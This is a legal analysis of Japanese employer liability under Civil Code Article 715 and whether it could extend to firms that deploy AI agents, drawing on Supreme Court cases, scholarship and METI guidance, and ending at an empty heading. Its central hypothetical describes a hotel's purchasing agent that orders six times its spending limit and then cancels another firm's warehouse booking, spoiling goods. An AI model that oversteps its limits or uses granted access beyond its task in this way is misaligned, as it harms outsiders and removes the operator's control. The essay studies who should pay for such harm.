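# Japanese employer liability (Civil Code Article 715) as a model for AI operators

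## What does Article 715 require before an employer must pay?

Under Article 715 of Japan's Civil Code, an employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes to outsiders in the course of the employer's business. This rule, called employer liability (使用者責任, *shiyōsha sekinin*), is a form of vicarious liability, which is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to that person. Courts have applied it to lorry crashes, forged promissory notes and fights on building sites. It is also a possible model for AI. Companies now give work to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps and choose and use tools without an instruction for each step. A firm might be liable for its agents on grounds similar to those that make it liable for its staff. The fit is awkward because an AI system is not a person who can commit a tort, and how awkward it is depends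 on what the Article requires when everyone involved is human.

### Negligence under Article 709

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the law makes someone pay damages to the person harmed. Japan's general tort rule, Article 709, makes a person liable if they have "intentionally or negligently infringed the rights or legally protected interests of another person", in the English translation on the government's Japanese Law Translation database.

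Matsumoto (2015), in *Tort law in Japan*, describes negligence in terms of two duties, to foresee the harmful consequences of one's conduct and to avoid them. The duty to avoid harm arises only where the harm was foreseeable, and both duties are judged by the standard of an ordinary, prudent person in the same circumstances. For example, a driver who turns right at a junction and hits a cyclist was negligent if a prudent driver would have expected a bicycle there and could have braked for it. Whether the driver was daydreaming or concentrating makes no difference in itself. Japanese courts also consider other concepts, such as the unlawfulness of an act, but Matsumoto notes that they look mainly to fault in cases of direct bodily injury.

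Under Article 709 alone, a victim must sue the employee, who may have little money, or show that the employer itself was negligent. Article 715 makes it easier for the victim to hold the employer liable.

### The three paragraphs of Article 715

Under paragraph 1, a person who employs another for a business must compensate for damage that the employee inflicts on a third party "with respect to the execution of that business". A proviso, the diligence defence, frees an employer who took reasonable care in appointing the employee and supervising the business, or whose care would have made no difference. (The English translation has "or" between appointing and supervising. The Japanese has 及び, "and", as does the paraphrase in Osaka Prefecture's *業務上の損害賠償* (2025), a piece of labour guidance, so the employer needs both.)

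Paragraph 2 puts the same liability on anyone who supervises the business on the employer's behalf, so a manager can be personally liable. In one case, a man managed a furniture company's sales office in Hakodate but lived in Akita and visited two or three times a month. A clerk there forged promissory notes with the seals in his keeping. The Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the manager's appeal, leaving him liable for the clerk's forgery.

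Paragraph 3 preserves the employer's right to reimbursement (求償), a claim by whoever paid the victim against another person who should bear all or part of the loss.

### A person under the employer's direction

Article 715 does not require an employment contract. Its verb is 使用する, "to use", and the test is who directs the work. In one case, a road-building company borrowed three trucks from another firm, along with their drivers and assistants. One assistant hauled gravel on the orders of the road builder's site supervisor, sometimes drove the truck himself, and slept in the road builder's bunkhouse. The truck owner gave him no instructions about the job. The Supreme Court treated him as the road builder's employee.

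Direction also determines how far liability extends. The Supreme Court held in another case that a main contractor is liable for harm done by a subcontractor's worker only if the main contractor's own direction and supervision reach that worker, directly or indirectly. Under Article 716, a customer who orders work from an independent contractor is not liable for harm the contractor does, unless the customer was negligent in the order or the instructions. A firm that manages the work closely is therefore more likely to be liable than one that does not.

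### A tort by the employee

Courts treat the employer's liability under Article 715 as liability for the employee's tort, although paragraph 1 requires only damage and does not use the word "tort". The Supreme Court has said that the employer owes the victim under Article 715, the employee owes the victim under Article 709, and payment by one discharges the other's debt. So the victim normally has to prove everything that Article 709 requires for a claim against the employee, including intent or negligence.

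On the usual view, the employee must also have had the legal capacity to be liable. Article 712 exempts minors who lack the intellect to appreciate their liability, and Article 713 exempts people who could not appreciate it at the time because of a mental disorder. In either case, Article 714 requires whoever has a statutory duty to supervise the person to pay instead.

If the driver at the junction took all the care a prudent driver would have taken and the cyclist was still hurt, the driver was not negligent and so committed no tort. The employer then owes nothing under Article 715, however much it earns from its lorries.

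### Harm in carrying out the business

Employers seldom instruct employees to do harm, so courts need a way to decide which wrongful acts count as part of the business. For dealings with outsiders, they use the outward-appearance test (外形理論), under which an act outside the employee's duties still counts if it looks from the outside like part of them. Kanda (神田, 1988), in *「事業ノ執行ニ付キ」に関する研究序説*, treats a ruling of 13 October 1926 as central to the theory's history. According to Shibata (柴田), in *民法715条に基づく使用者の負担および使用者と被用者との求償関係に関する一考察（二）*, a head of general affairs who managed his company's share certificates had forged some for his own ends and used them as security at an Osaka rice exchange. The court set aside a judgment that had cleared the company of liability.

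The Supreme Court later called the test settled, citing its rulings of 1957, 1961 and 30 November 1965. In that later case, the foreman of a construction site had issued a promissory note for 2.2 million yen in the company's name. His job was to run the site and report to the authorities. The branch office paid nearly all the bills, leaving him petty cash of about 20,000 yen a month, and the site had no current account at any bank. His suppliers knew all this. The Court said that, without some special circumstance, issuing such a note could not appear to be part of a foreman's job, and it sent the case back instead of ruling for the victim.

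Much depends on how close the employee's actual work was to the wrongful act. In one Supreme Court case, an accounts clerk routinely prepared his company's notes, leaving only the president's seal to be added. He met the test when he completed a note himself with a seal he found in the office. In another case, a deposit manager who forged a cheque did not meet it, and the Supreme Court noted that he had no authority to draw up cheques and no custody of the seals.

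On 2 November 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that a victim has no claim against the employer if the employee was acting outside his authority, even if he appeared to be acting within it, and the victim knew this or failed to know it through gross negligence. In that case, a bank's branch manager had accepted notes worth 30 million yen and promised to get them discounted through another company's credit line. This broke the bank's rules, and he did not tell head office. The customer's finance director and accounting chief had negotiated with him in person. The Court doubted that two people with their experience could have missed the irregularity and ordered a new hearing on the point.

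The Court has also been generous to victims who did not rely on appearances. Shibata describes a car salesman who missed the last train after a film, took a company car without permission and killed a cyclist while driving home. In 1964 the Supreme Court upheld the employer's liability.

Violence needs a different test, because assaulting someone does not seem to be part of any job. In a case the Supreme Court decided on 18 November 1969, a plumber laying water pipes asked another worker to lend him a saw. The man threw it towards him, they argued, and the plumber assaulted him. The plumber's employer had to pay because carrying out the business had led to the assault and the two were closely connected. The Supreme Court reasoned in the same way about two sushi delivery men who drove with their right indicator on, almost collided with a car whose driver expected them to turn, and attacked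 him when he swore at them. But the connection can be too weak. When two concrete-lorry drivers quarrelled over loading one afternoon and fought in the changing room the next morning, the Supreme Court dismissed the injured man's appeal against the company.

### The diligence defence in practice

Article 715 presumes that the employer was careless, but its proviso lets the employer avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. As written, this defence is generous, much like the one in section 831 of the German Civil Code, but Japanese courts have long disregarded it in almost every case. In practice, the employer's liability is close to strict once the employee's tort is established. This makes the rule similar to the common law, which has no such defence.

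### Why the employer pays

The Supreme Court of Japan's judgment in *債務確認請求本訴，求償金請求反訴事件* (28 February 2020) gives two reasons for the rule. An employer profits from its employees' work, and by extending its business through them it increases the danger of harm to others. The employer should therefore bear the damage, as a fair way of sharing the loss. Japanese lawyers call the first reason 報償責任 (whoever takes the profit bears the loss) and the second 危険責任 (whoever creates a danger answers for it).

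Shibata offers a more precise version of the argument from danger, reasoning that even an employer who did all the work alone would sometimes be careless, so ordinary carelessness is a risk of the business, whoever does the work. The jurist Okamatsu Santarō had argued similarly in 1916 that people in hectic and dangerous jobs cannot avoid slight faults, and that anyone who hesitated at every step could not do the job.

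Lawyers still dispute whether the employer bears the employee's liability (代位責任) or its own. On the first view, the employer is little more than a guarantor in case the employee cannot pay, so the employee should ultimately bear the whole loss. On the second, the employer is liable for the risks of its enterprise and should bear some of the loss itself. The Osaka High Court took the first view in the litigation that led to the 2020 judgment. The Supreme Court rejected it and held that an employer may have to bear all or part of the loss in relation to the employee as well as the victim. This is hard to reconcile with a mere guarantee, but the court kept the requirement that the employee commit a tort, so it left the theoretical question partly open.

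### Who bears the loss in the end

Long before 2020, the courts had limited how much employers could recover from their employees. In a case the Supreme Court decided on 8 July 1976, a fuel haulier with about fifty staff had insured its vehicles against injury to people but, to save money, not against damage to property. An employee who normally drove small trucks was filling in as the driver of a tanker nearly full of heavy oil. As traffic thickened, he followed too closely and hit the vehicle ahead. He earned about 45,000 yen a month, and his work record was average or better. The Court held that an employer may recover only what good faith and a fair sharing of loss allow. The relevant factors are the nature and scale of the business, its facilities, the employee's duties, working conditions and attitude, the manner of the harmful act, and how far the employer had taken care to prevent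 such harm or spread the loss. On these facts, the company could recover only a quarter of the compensation it had paid and a quarter of its own damage.

The ruling did not settle whether an employee who pays the victim first can recover money from the employer. In the 2020 case, a lorry driver had hit and killed a cyclist. His employer, a haulier with more than 30 billion yen of capital, had no motor insurance on any of its vehicles. One of the victim's sons settled with the company for 13 million yen. The other sued the driver, who deposited 15.52 million yen for him and then claimed that sum from his former employer. Kusumoto (久須本) reports in *使用者責任が成立する場合における被用者から使用者への求償の可否* that the trial court put the company's share at 75 per cent and awarded the driver about 8.4 million yen. The High Court awarded him nothing.

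The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an employee who has compensated the victim may claim a fair amount from the employer. It saw no good reason for the employer's share to depend on who pays first, and it sent the case back for the amount to be set. Two judges added that for accidents in normal work, a driver's share against a large listed haulier will often be very small and may be zero. They reasoned that a company with many drivers can treat crashes as a predictable cost, while one judgment can ruin a driver. The company's choice to go without insurance also counted against it.

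Suppose a driver on an ordinary delivery negligently causes 10 million yen of damage, and a court applies the 1976 proportion. The victim may claim the full amount from either the employer or the driver, but can collect it only once.

| What happens | Victim receives | Reimbursement | Employer finally bears | Driver finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer pays | 10 million | 2.5 million from driver to employer | 7.5 million | 2.5 million |
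| Driver pays | 10 million | 7.5 million from employer to driver | 7.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Employer pays, driver has no money | 10 million | none | 10 million | 0 |

An employee may have to reimburse more than a quarter. Shibata finds that lower courts have granted employers full reimbursement where the employee broke the employer's rules on purpose, as in fraud, embezzlement or an unauthorised private trip in a company car. If the driver in the example had taken the lorry on such a trip, he could owe the employer the whole 10 million, and the victim could still claim from the employer. But employees do not always bear the full loss, even for deliberate wrongs. In 2015 the Tokyo District Court let an employer recover only 70 per cent from a worker who had attacked a colleague, because the two were known to be on bad terms and the employer had done too little about it.

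## How would the rule be extended to those who deploy AI agents?

Article 715 covers people whom an employer uses for a business. A court could extend it to AI agents only through application by analogy (類推適用), which means applying a provision to a case its words do not cover because the reasons for the provision also hold there. Japanese courts have done this with other parts of the Code. Article 416 limits damages for breach of contract, partly by what was foreseeable, and courts have long applied it by analogy to torts. Murata and Ohsawa (2025), in *L’I.A et la responsabilité civile*, report strong criticism of this practice. Critics say that a foreseeability test suits parties to a contract, but that most accidents happen suddenly between strangers. Applying Article 715 to AI agents by analogy would raise the same question of whether the reasons for the rule carry over.

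### Support among Japanese scholars

The analogy has little explicit support in Japanese writing on AI. In the Japanese report for a June 2025 conference of the Association Henri Capitant, a society of civil-law jurists, Murata and Ohsawa look for existing rules that could cover harm from AI. They discuss Articles 709 and 717, product liability and the statute on motor accidents. They do not propose applying Article 715 by analogy, and they mention employers only in the usual case, where an employer is liable alongside an employee who was at fault. They report that some authors favour a reform that would impose strict liability for machines in general, with or without AI.

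The law journal *Hōritsu Jihō* published a feature on AI and the Civil Code in August 2022. In the introduction, Suizu (水津) lists articles by Yonemura and Hashimoto among five on AI's autonomy, but attributes no view on Article 715 to either. Shikata (四方, 2023), in *AI（人工知能）の私法上の法的性質についての一考察*, focuses on whether AI could have legal personality. Matsushita (松下), in *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理*, compares users and their AI agents to employers and employees, but only in the economist's sense of delegating work to someone who is hard to observe. The guidance that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued in April 2026 centres on general tort and product liability, according to METI's *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き 概要資料* (2026).

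*アシモフの原則の終焉* (Natsui 夏井, 2017) comes closest to extending the rule to those who deploy AI agents. Natsui points out that a company that replaced all its staff with machines or agent programs would still be the same company, with rights and duties. If an AI system sells goods, its owner or manager acquires the right to the price, so the same person should owe damages when the system hurts someone. Natsui would therefore treat anyone who releases an agent on a network and profits from it as having tacitly agreed to bear all the damage it causes, barring special circumstances such as a public interest.

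Natsui presents this as a reading of existing law, but derives it from foreseeability and consent rather than from Article 715. It also goes further than Article 715, because the owner may have to pay even if nobody was careless.

### The clerk and the software

Natsui's reasons overlap with the two that the Supreme Court has given for employer liability, profit and danger. The analogy can start from those.

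Suppose a hotel company employs a clerk to buy food, and the clerk carelessly harms an outsider. The company must pay under Article 715. If it then gives the job to an AI agent, it still profits from the purchasing and also saves a salary, while outsiders still face the danger of mistakes. An outsider harmed by the same mistake suffers the same loss and may not know whether a person or a program caused it. The reasons for making the company pay still hold, so the victim should not be worse off because software replaced the clerk.

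A person harmed by an AI agent needs the rule more in one respect, because they can sue only the firms behind the agent, while a person harmed by a clerk can also sue the clerk. Making companies liable for their clerks but not their agents would also give them a reason to automate, even where clerks did the job more safely.

The argument has limits. The hotel does not keep all the profit, because the agent's provider charges for it. The agent may also make fewer mistakes than the clerk, although employers are liable for the rare mistakes of excellent clerks too. More importantly, equal treatment entitles the victim only to what a clerk's victim would have received. If a careful clerk could have caused the same harm without negligence, the hotel would have owed nothing, so equal treatment is no reason for it to pay when an agent causes that harm.

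Contract lawyers in Japan already compare AI with human helpers. On the majority view described by Murata and Ohsawa, liability depends largely on the role the contract gives the AI. If a party has promised only to make proper efforts and its AI acts outside that role, the party is in breach and cannot use the AI's conduct as an excuse. The party must also choose and supervise the AI properly. These points resemble the elements of Article 715, but an outsider has no contract that defines the AI's role, so tort law must define it.

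### A purchasing agent that goes too far

Suppose the hotel's agent may spend up to 500,000 yen per order and can log in to the booking system of a refrigerated warehouse that the hotel shares with other firms. Before a banquet, it orders 3 million yen worth of tuna and finds no room to store it. So it cancels a caterer's booking, the warehouse staff move the caterer's stock out, and food worth 2 million yen spoils.

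The tuna seller's claim is mainly contractual. If the order binds the hotel, the seller can demand the price and does not need tort law. Nakaya (中谷, 2025), in *AIを利用した意思表示と錯誤取消に関する一考察*, describes three German theories of such orders. They treat the AI as a tool, as a representative, or as the source of a separate liability for the trust it creates. Shikata reports a Japanese view that a contract can arise if the user has let the AI buy goods with the user's ID and password. The caterer has no contract with the hotel and must rely on tort.

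### Who would be the employer?

Under Article 715, the employer is whoever directs the work. The hotel chose the task, supplied the log-in and could stop the agent, so it is in much the same position as the road builder whose site supervisor gave orders to another firm's assistant. But other firms also shape what the agent does. Matsushita distinguishes the developer of the underlying model, the designer who builds and provides the agent service, and the business that uses it. The developer's training and the provider's settings affect every purchase, and the hotel may know little about either.

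If the hotel had instead hired a purchasing service that ran its own agents and reported only the results, the service would look like an independent contractor. Article 716 would normally protect the hotel from liability, and the service would be the agents' employer. If the hotel sets the goals and the provider monitors and corrects the agent day to day, a court might find that both direct it.

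Scholars disagree about a similar problem with self-driving cars. A 1955 statute makes whoever operates a car for their own benefit liable for injuries, with very few exceptions. Murata and Ohsawa report that some scholars would apply it to an owner who only sets the destination, while others object that such an owner has no control over the car. The same objection applies to an operator, meaning a firm that uses an AI system in its own affairs, if it gives the agent a goal and lets the agent choose the steps. But if directing an agent meant choosing its steps, operators could reduce their liability by giving their agents more freedom. It makes more sense to ask who sets the goal, grants access and can stop the work.

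### When an agent exceeds its permissions

Exceeding a limit would not by itself take the agent outside the hotel's business. Under the outward-appearance test, an order from the hotel's account would count as ordinary purchasing even at six times the limit, unless the seller knew about the limit or missed it through gross negligence.

The caterer did not rely on appearances, so a court would probably look at how closely the cancellation was connected to the agent's work. The connection is close because the agent was storing goods it had bought and used a log-in that the hotel had given it. The connection would be much weaker if the agent had no storage duties and had broken into the warehouse's system. If the agent handled bookings but found the password in a shared folder, the hotel would probably still be liable, like the company whose accounts clerk completed a promissory note with a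 seal he found in the office.

Access to systems may matter more for agents than for clerks. An operator can give a general-purpose agent free access to its systems for a narrow task, and outsiders cannot infer the agent's duties from a job title. If courts considered the access granted as well as the task, operators would have a reason to limit access.

### Care in choosing and supervising an agent

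Careful selection would mean testing the agent on purchasing tasks and checking the provider's information about the agent's limits. Supervision could include software that blocks orders above 500,000 yen, instead of just an instruction not to place them. The hotel could also restrict the agent's log-in to the hotel's own bookings and require a person to approve cancellations.

Careful selection and supervision are both difficult in practice. Matsushita cites an index of 30 agent systems, published in February 2026, in which 25 disclosed no results of internal safety tests and 23 had no information on outside testing. A hotel, for example, cannot choose carefully between products if it cannot find out how safe they are. On supervision, Matsushita notes that Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents calls for human approval at important points but gives no method for identifying them,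 although an agent may make thousands of small decisions.

If courts disregarded the diligence defence for agents, as they almost always do for human employees, the hotel would have to pay however good its controls were. If they allowed the defence only for agents, someone harmed by an agent would be worse off than someone harmed by a clerk, which the analogy is supposed to prevent. Natsui would give owners a narrow defence if they confine a system to a set range and manage it properly there, but would make someone who lets a cleaning robot loose on a public road pay for all the harm it causes.

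Another difficulty is that paragraph 2 of Article 715 could make the hotel's purchasing manager personally liable for the agent. Matsushita mentions the "moral crumple zone", in which a person formally answers for an automated system but has little real chance to intervene. A manager in charge of hundreds of agents could easily be in this position. An extension of Article 715 should therefore omit paragraph 2 or limit it to managers with real control.

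### Whom could the operator claim from?

Unlike the fuel haulier in the 1976 case, the hotel cannot recover anything from whoever did the work, because its agent has no assets. It would have to claim from the provider or developer instead. Morita (森田, 2017), in *AIの法規整をめぐる基本的な考え方*, writes that a user who has paid the victim can do so, in contract or tort, if the fault lay in the AI's design or in how a product used it. According to Murata and Ohsawa, courts divide the loss between jointly liable parties by the gravity of their fault or their contribution to the harm.

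These claims are hard to win. Murata and Ohsawa explain that Japan's product liability statute covers only movable things, so it does not cover software by itself. The defect must also exist when the product is delivered, which rules out defects from later updates, and a defect inside a "black box" may be hard to prove. Motor insurers who have compensated victims face a similar problem of proof and almost never claim from manufacturers.

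Contracts can reduce the claim further. If the provider's terms cap its liability at 600,000 yen, the hotel bears at least 1.4 million yen of the caterer's 2 million yen loss, even if the provider's mistake caused all of it. The cap may fail if the provider acted intentionally or with gross negligence, as METI's *第２回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2025) notes for exemption clauses.

Shikata discusses giving the agent its own fund for paying claims. Under Roman law, a slave could trade with a fund called the *peculium*. Creditors could enforce judgments against the fund, and the master was liable only up to its value. A similar fund of 1 million yen would give the caterer something to claim against. But if it also capped the hotel's liability, which Article 715 does not do, half the loss would go unpaid.

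### Supervisors, structures and animals

Three nearby articles of the Civil Code also make a person liable for harm caused by someone or something in their charge, and none of them requires a tort by an employee.

Article 714, on supervisors of people without capacity, seems to suit AI agents, which cannot be liable either, except that no statute gives anyone a duty to supervise an AI agent, whereas the duty to supervise a child is statutory. Natsui compares self-learning systems to children, whom parents can raise but not fully control. Kakumoto (角本, 2023), in *Society 5.0におけるプライバシーの民事上の保護*, lists an earlier article by Kakumoto on whether providers of digital services can count as supervisors, or as people in a comparable position. Treating an AI agent's provider this way could shift liability from the hotel to the provider, who may be better able to monitor and correct the agent but has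 less say over its job.

Article 717 covers defective structures on land. The possessor is liable first, but if the possessor took proper care, the owner is liable even without fault. Murata and Ohsawa apply the article to an irrigation system that floods fields because its AI misreads the soil sensors. The system is fixed to the land, so it counts as a structure, and it may be defective if it cannot make suitable decisions. This approach works well for buildings and installations but not for a purchasing agent that exists only as software.

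Article 718 makes the possessor of an animal pay for the harm it does, unless the possessor proves that they took reasonable care for an animal of that kind and nature. Like an agent, an animal can act unpredictably and cannot commit a tort. But it is unclear who possesses an agent that runs on a provider's servers under a customer's instructions, and Article 718 has no test for whether the harm arose in the possessor's business. Article 715 does, which makes it the better fit for agents that do office work, even though they cannot commit the tort it requires.

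### Would negligence rules work better?

Morita argues on economic grounds for negligence liability, or for strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. No developer can prepare an AI system for every situation, so accidents have several sources. The developer may train the system on poor data, the manufacturer may build it into a product badly, the user may misuse it, and any of them may fail to pass on information about the system's limits. In Morita's view, strict liability for one party without that defence gives the others no reason to take care.

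Suppose the hotel and an outsider can each take care at a cost of 15. Expected harm is 100 if neither does, 60 if only one does and 20 if both do. The total cost of care and expected harm is lowest, at 50, when both take care.

| Rule | What the parties do | Cost to hotel | Cost to outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no defence | Only the hotel takes care | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Negligence | Both take care | 15 | 35 | 50 |
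| Strict liability with contributory negligence | Both take care | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Under plain strict liability, the outsider receives full compensation whether or not they take care, so they have no reason to spend 15 on care. The other two rules give both parties a reason to take care, but differ in who bears the remaining harm of 20.

Morita does not discuss Article 715, but extending the article to agents would be less vulnerable to this argument than plain strict liability. Murata and Ohsawa note that a victim's own fault reduces tort damages in Japan but does not eliminate them. This reduction gives outsiders some reason to be careful. Many of them, like the caterer, could have done little to prevent the harm anyway.

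Morita's caveats also support operator liability. A negligence rule works only if courts set the right standard of care, and Morita assumes that the parties can prove what went wrong, while accepting that this will often be difficult with complex AI. A negligence rule also doesn't limit how often a careful user runs the system. Whoever bears the remaining loss has a reason to consider how often it runs, and Morita thinks the loss should fall on a party who can easily insure against it. The hotel decides how many jobs to give its agent and can probably insure against the harm more easily than a stranger can.

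Some members of METI's study group worried that people would stop using AI if users bore all the responsibility for final decisions. But if companies were liable for AI agents only when the companies themselves were negligent, the law would favour using agents over employing people. Applying the same rule to both would leave companies to choose whichever did the job at the lower cost, including the cost of accidents.

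Morita's argument is stronger for providers. If the hotel must pay the caterer but cannot recover from the provider, the provider has little reason other than the fear of losing customers to make the agent safer. Morita suggests courts should first examine whether the user was negligent and, if not, presume that the parties further up the chain caused the accident. Article 715 would make the hotel pay first, so the provider would bear the loss only if the hotel's claim for reimbursement succeeded.

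## What happens when no human employee was at fault?

An employer is liable under Article 715 only if its employee committed a tort, and an AI system cannot commit one. Tort liability under Article 709 applies to persons, meaning human beings and organisations with legal personality, such as companies. An AI system is neither, so it has no duty of care to breach and no capacity to be liable.

If someone on the hotel's staff was careless in setting up the purchasing agent, the caterer can rely on that person's tort, and Article 715 applies as usual. The difficulty arises when all the staff took reasonable care, or when the caterer cannot prove that any of them didn't.

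Warehouses already face this problem. When a forklift injures someone, courts have usually found the driver negligent and then held the employer liable. A mobile robot that carries the same pallets has no driver. According to METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), nobody can be liable as a driver for the software's decisions, so only the robot's manufacturer and the firm that uses it could be liable.

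To apply Article 715 when no human employee was at fault, a court would need a substitute for the employee's tort. It could compare the AI's conduct with that of a reasonable employee, ask only whether the harm was unlawful, or treat the liability as the operator's own.

### Comparing the AI with a reasonable employee

Negligence in Japan is an objective standard, so a court could compare an AI's conduct with a careful person's without deciding whether the AI has a mind.

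METI uses a similar comparison to help decide whether a warehouse robot is defective. In one example, a worker walks into the robot's path and a software bug makes it brake too late. A forklift driver might well have seen the worker and stopped. In another, the robot's camera fails to recognise a worker carrying a large stepladder sideways, and the worker suddenly steps in front of the robot. A forklift driver would probably have hit the worker too. If courts used this comparison under Article 715, the operator would be liable for the first collision but not the second, as it would be with a human driver.

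The comparison with a human employee is harder if no human could do the job in the same way. Suppose an AI customer-support agent searches ten thousand pages and answers in two seconds. If a court compared it to a person with two seconds to answer, hardly any error would count as negligent, because that person would miss almost everything. Giving the person unlimited time would make nearly every error negligent, and the operator's liability would be close to strict. To keep the analogy, a court should imagine an employee doing the job as people normally do it, with ordinary time and ordinary documents.

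Another objection is that an AI may be safer than people overall and still make mistakes that no person would make. At the third meeting of METI's study group, a member argued that a statistically safe robot is not defective just because it caused an accident that a human would have avoided. The member feared that liability for every rare error would discourage development (METI, *第3回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨*, 2025). That argument concerned manufacturers and is weaker for operators under Article 715, because an employee's good record does not excuse the employer from paying for a careless mistake.

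The standard may also change. METI expects that as reliable AI becomes common, courts may compare a system with other systems instead of with people. An operator could then be liable for an error that no careful employee would have avoided, and the analogy between the AI and an employee would no longer apply.

### Requiring only an unlawful act

Paragraph 1 of Article 715 mentions only damage, so a court could drop the fault requirement and ask whether the AI's act was unlawful. That test would still exclude many claims involving some types of interests.

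In one of METI's examples, a landlord uses AI to screen applicants, and the system treats women much less favourably than men. A landlord may normally choose its tenants, so unequal results are not always unlawful. Whether they are unlawful depends on how important the characteristic (here, sex) is to the tenancy, how much the refusal harms the applicant, and whether the landlord has a rational purpose and uses appropriate means. A court can examine some of this from the results, for instance by checking whether the system approves 80 per cent of qualified men but only 60 per cent of qualified women.

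METI treats the landlord's negligence as a separate question. In a variant of the example, people who share political beliefs about work settle in one area and often change jobs. The system learns to treat living there as a risk and rejects them at a high rate. The landlord could hardly have foreseen this when it introduced the system, so it was not negligent at that point. If the rejections were unlawful, a no-fault test would make the landlord liable from the first one.

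Courts decide physical injury claims mainly on fault, so a test of unlawfulness alone would exclude very few of them. Without a fault requirement, the warehouse operator would also have to pay the worker with the stepladder, even though a careful forklift driver would probably have hit them too. That would be strict liability, which gives the victim more than Article 715 would if an employee had been driving.

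### Treating the liability as the operator's own

If a court interpreted Article 715 as making employers liable in their own right, the AI would not need to commit a tort. But the court would then have to decide what the operator is liable for.

If an AI operator is liable for the risks of its business, it is strictly liable for any harm its agent causes in carrying out that business. A comment at the study group's third meeting points in this direction. A member doubted that a landlord should escape liability because its AI was a black box, and suggested that anyone who uses such an AI's results as they stand might be responsible for what happens inside it. The member left open whether this would need new legislation.

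If the operator is liable only for choosing or supervising the agent carelessly, the rule is ordinary negligence with a reversed burden of proof. Reversing the burden would help victims, since developers, providers and users hold most of the technical records and may refuse to produce them by claiming trade secrecy. But courts would have to revive the diligence defence for AI alone, so people harmed by an AI agent would be worse off than people harmed by a human employee.

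Suppose the hotel chose and supervised its purchasing agent with care, and the agent cancelled the caterer's booking. The result depends on whether the warehouse's system correctly showed the booking as valid or wrongly showed it as expired. If it showed the booking as expired, a careful clerk would have cancelled it too.

| What the court asks | Booking shown as valid | Booking wrongly shown as expired | Kind of liability |
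|---|---|---|---|
| Would a reasonable employee have done this? | Hotel pays | Hotel does not pay | Close to Article 715 |
| Was the damage unlawful? | Hotel pays | Hotel pays | Strict, for damage to property |
| Did the harm arise from the hotel's business? | Hotel pays | Hotel pays | Strict |
| Did the hotel choose and supervise with care? | Hotel does not pay | Hotel does not pay | Negligence, with the burden on the hotel |

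Only the comparison with a reasonable employee gives the caterer the same result in both situations as if a clerk had done the job.

### METI's two categories of AI

METI instead looked for negligence by the people and firms around the AI. Its study group met four times between August 2025 and January 2026. At the first meeting, a member described the aim as working out how Article 709 applies to AI without changing concepts such as negligence and causation, according to METI's *第1回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025).

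The resulting guidance, which does not bind courts, divides AI into two categories by how people use it. The first, assistive/supportive AI, helps a person who makes the final judgment. METI considers most current systems to be in this category. The user must take the care that anyone in that position should take, and relying on an AI neither raises nor lowers the standard. A lawyer who cites precedents that an AI invented is judged like any other lawyer who failed to check whether cited precedents existed.

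Dependable/substitutive AI replaces all or part of human judgment. Since nobody judges the individual case, there may be no human decision to criticise. METI looked for a precedent in two Supreme Court rulings on cash machines.

In the case decided in 1993, someone had withdrawn a customer's money with the genuine card and the correct PIN. A person with some computer skill could decode the PIN from the card's magnetic stripe using a commercially available reader. The Court held that the bank could rely on a term excluding its liability unless there were exceptional circumstances, such as poor management of PINs. In 2003 the Court added that a bank is free of negligence only if it took care, in setting up and managing the whole system, to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible. This included telling depositors clearly that they could withdraw money by machine.

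A cash machine does a cashier's job, much as an AI agent does a clerk's. On METI's reading, the Court examined how the bank had installed and run the system instead of looking for a careless decision about one withdrawal. METI would therefore ask whether a firm took care in building and running its whole work process, including the AI.

The rulings are an indirect precedent because they concerned banks' duties to their depositors, not torts. At the fourth meeting, a member warned against suggesting that the rulings led directly to the new category, according to METI's *第4回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2026). The final text presents METI's test as an extension of the rulings.

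### When a firm may rely on the AI

METI would apply this test to a system provided to replace human judgment only if the system meets two conditions. First, the AI must be necessary, meaning that it brings benefits that would be hard to achieve with a person making the final judgment, such as handling more cases than people could or working when staff are hard to find. Second, its work must normally be at least as accurate and safe as that of a reasonable person in the same job.

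A firm can meet the second condition with an imperfect AI if people or other systems make up for its weaknesses. When the AI's work is hard to compare with human work, METI would also let courts weigh the AI's benefits against its risks, unless the AI might cause serious harm such as death or injury to health.

If the AI meets both conditions and the firm builds and runs the process properly, the firm has no duty to find and correct every wrong output. In METI's example, an inspection company uses AI and X-rays to look for metal in bags. Under specified conditions, the system finds about 98 per cent of objects 1 mm or larger, and people check the images with uncertain results. The process is more accurate than human inspection alone and takes about half the time. In the fourth year, the AI misses a 2 cm knife blade hidden behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a consumer.

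The inspection company would not be negligent just because the AI missed that blade. The consumer could still claim from the bag's manufacturer, which is liable for defective products even if it was not negligent. Someone harmed by an agent that exists only as software may have no such alternative.

At the first meeting, a member suggested a somewhat lighter duty for users of highly accurate AI. At the second, others argued that the duty changes from doing the work carefully to making sure the system works properly, and is no lighter, according to METI's *第2回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025). The firm may have to make at least as much effort as before, but a person harmed by one wrong output may still lose a claim they would have had against the employer of a careless inspector.

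### A driver who follows the AI's route

The guidance does apply Article 715 where a human employee was negligent. In hypothetical case 1, a trucking company uses AI to plan delivery routes. It tells its drivers to normally follow these routes, but trains them to check the road and choose another route if necessary. The AI routes a large vehicle down a narrow road in poor condition. The driver hesitates, but goes ahead because the schedule is tight and there are penalties for delay. The vehicle runs off the road, damaging a customer's goods.

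The AI is assistive because it cannot observe the road as the driver can. The driver was probably negligent, unless the danger was very hard to detect, and his negligence would make the haulier liable under Article 715. The AI's developer is unlikely to be liable because it had explained that drivers must check the road.

If the haulier had ordered its drivers always to obey the AI, the driver might be less to blame. METI's *第1回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2025) presents an early version of the case, in which such an order raised the question of whether the haulier had breached its own duty to organise the work properly. The final guidance refers instead to possible fault by the employees who gave the order, but in both versions the possible fault lies in a human decision.

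### Three claims over one wrong answer

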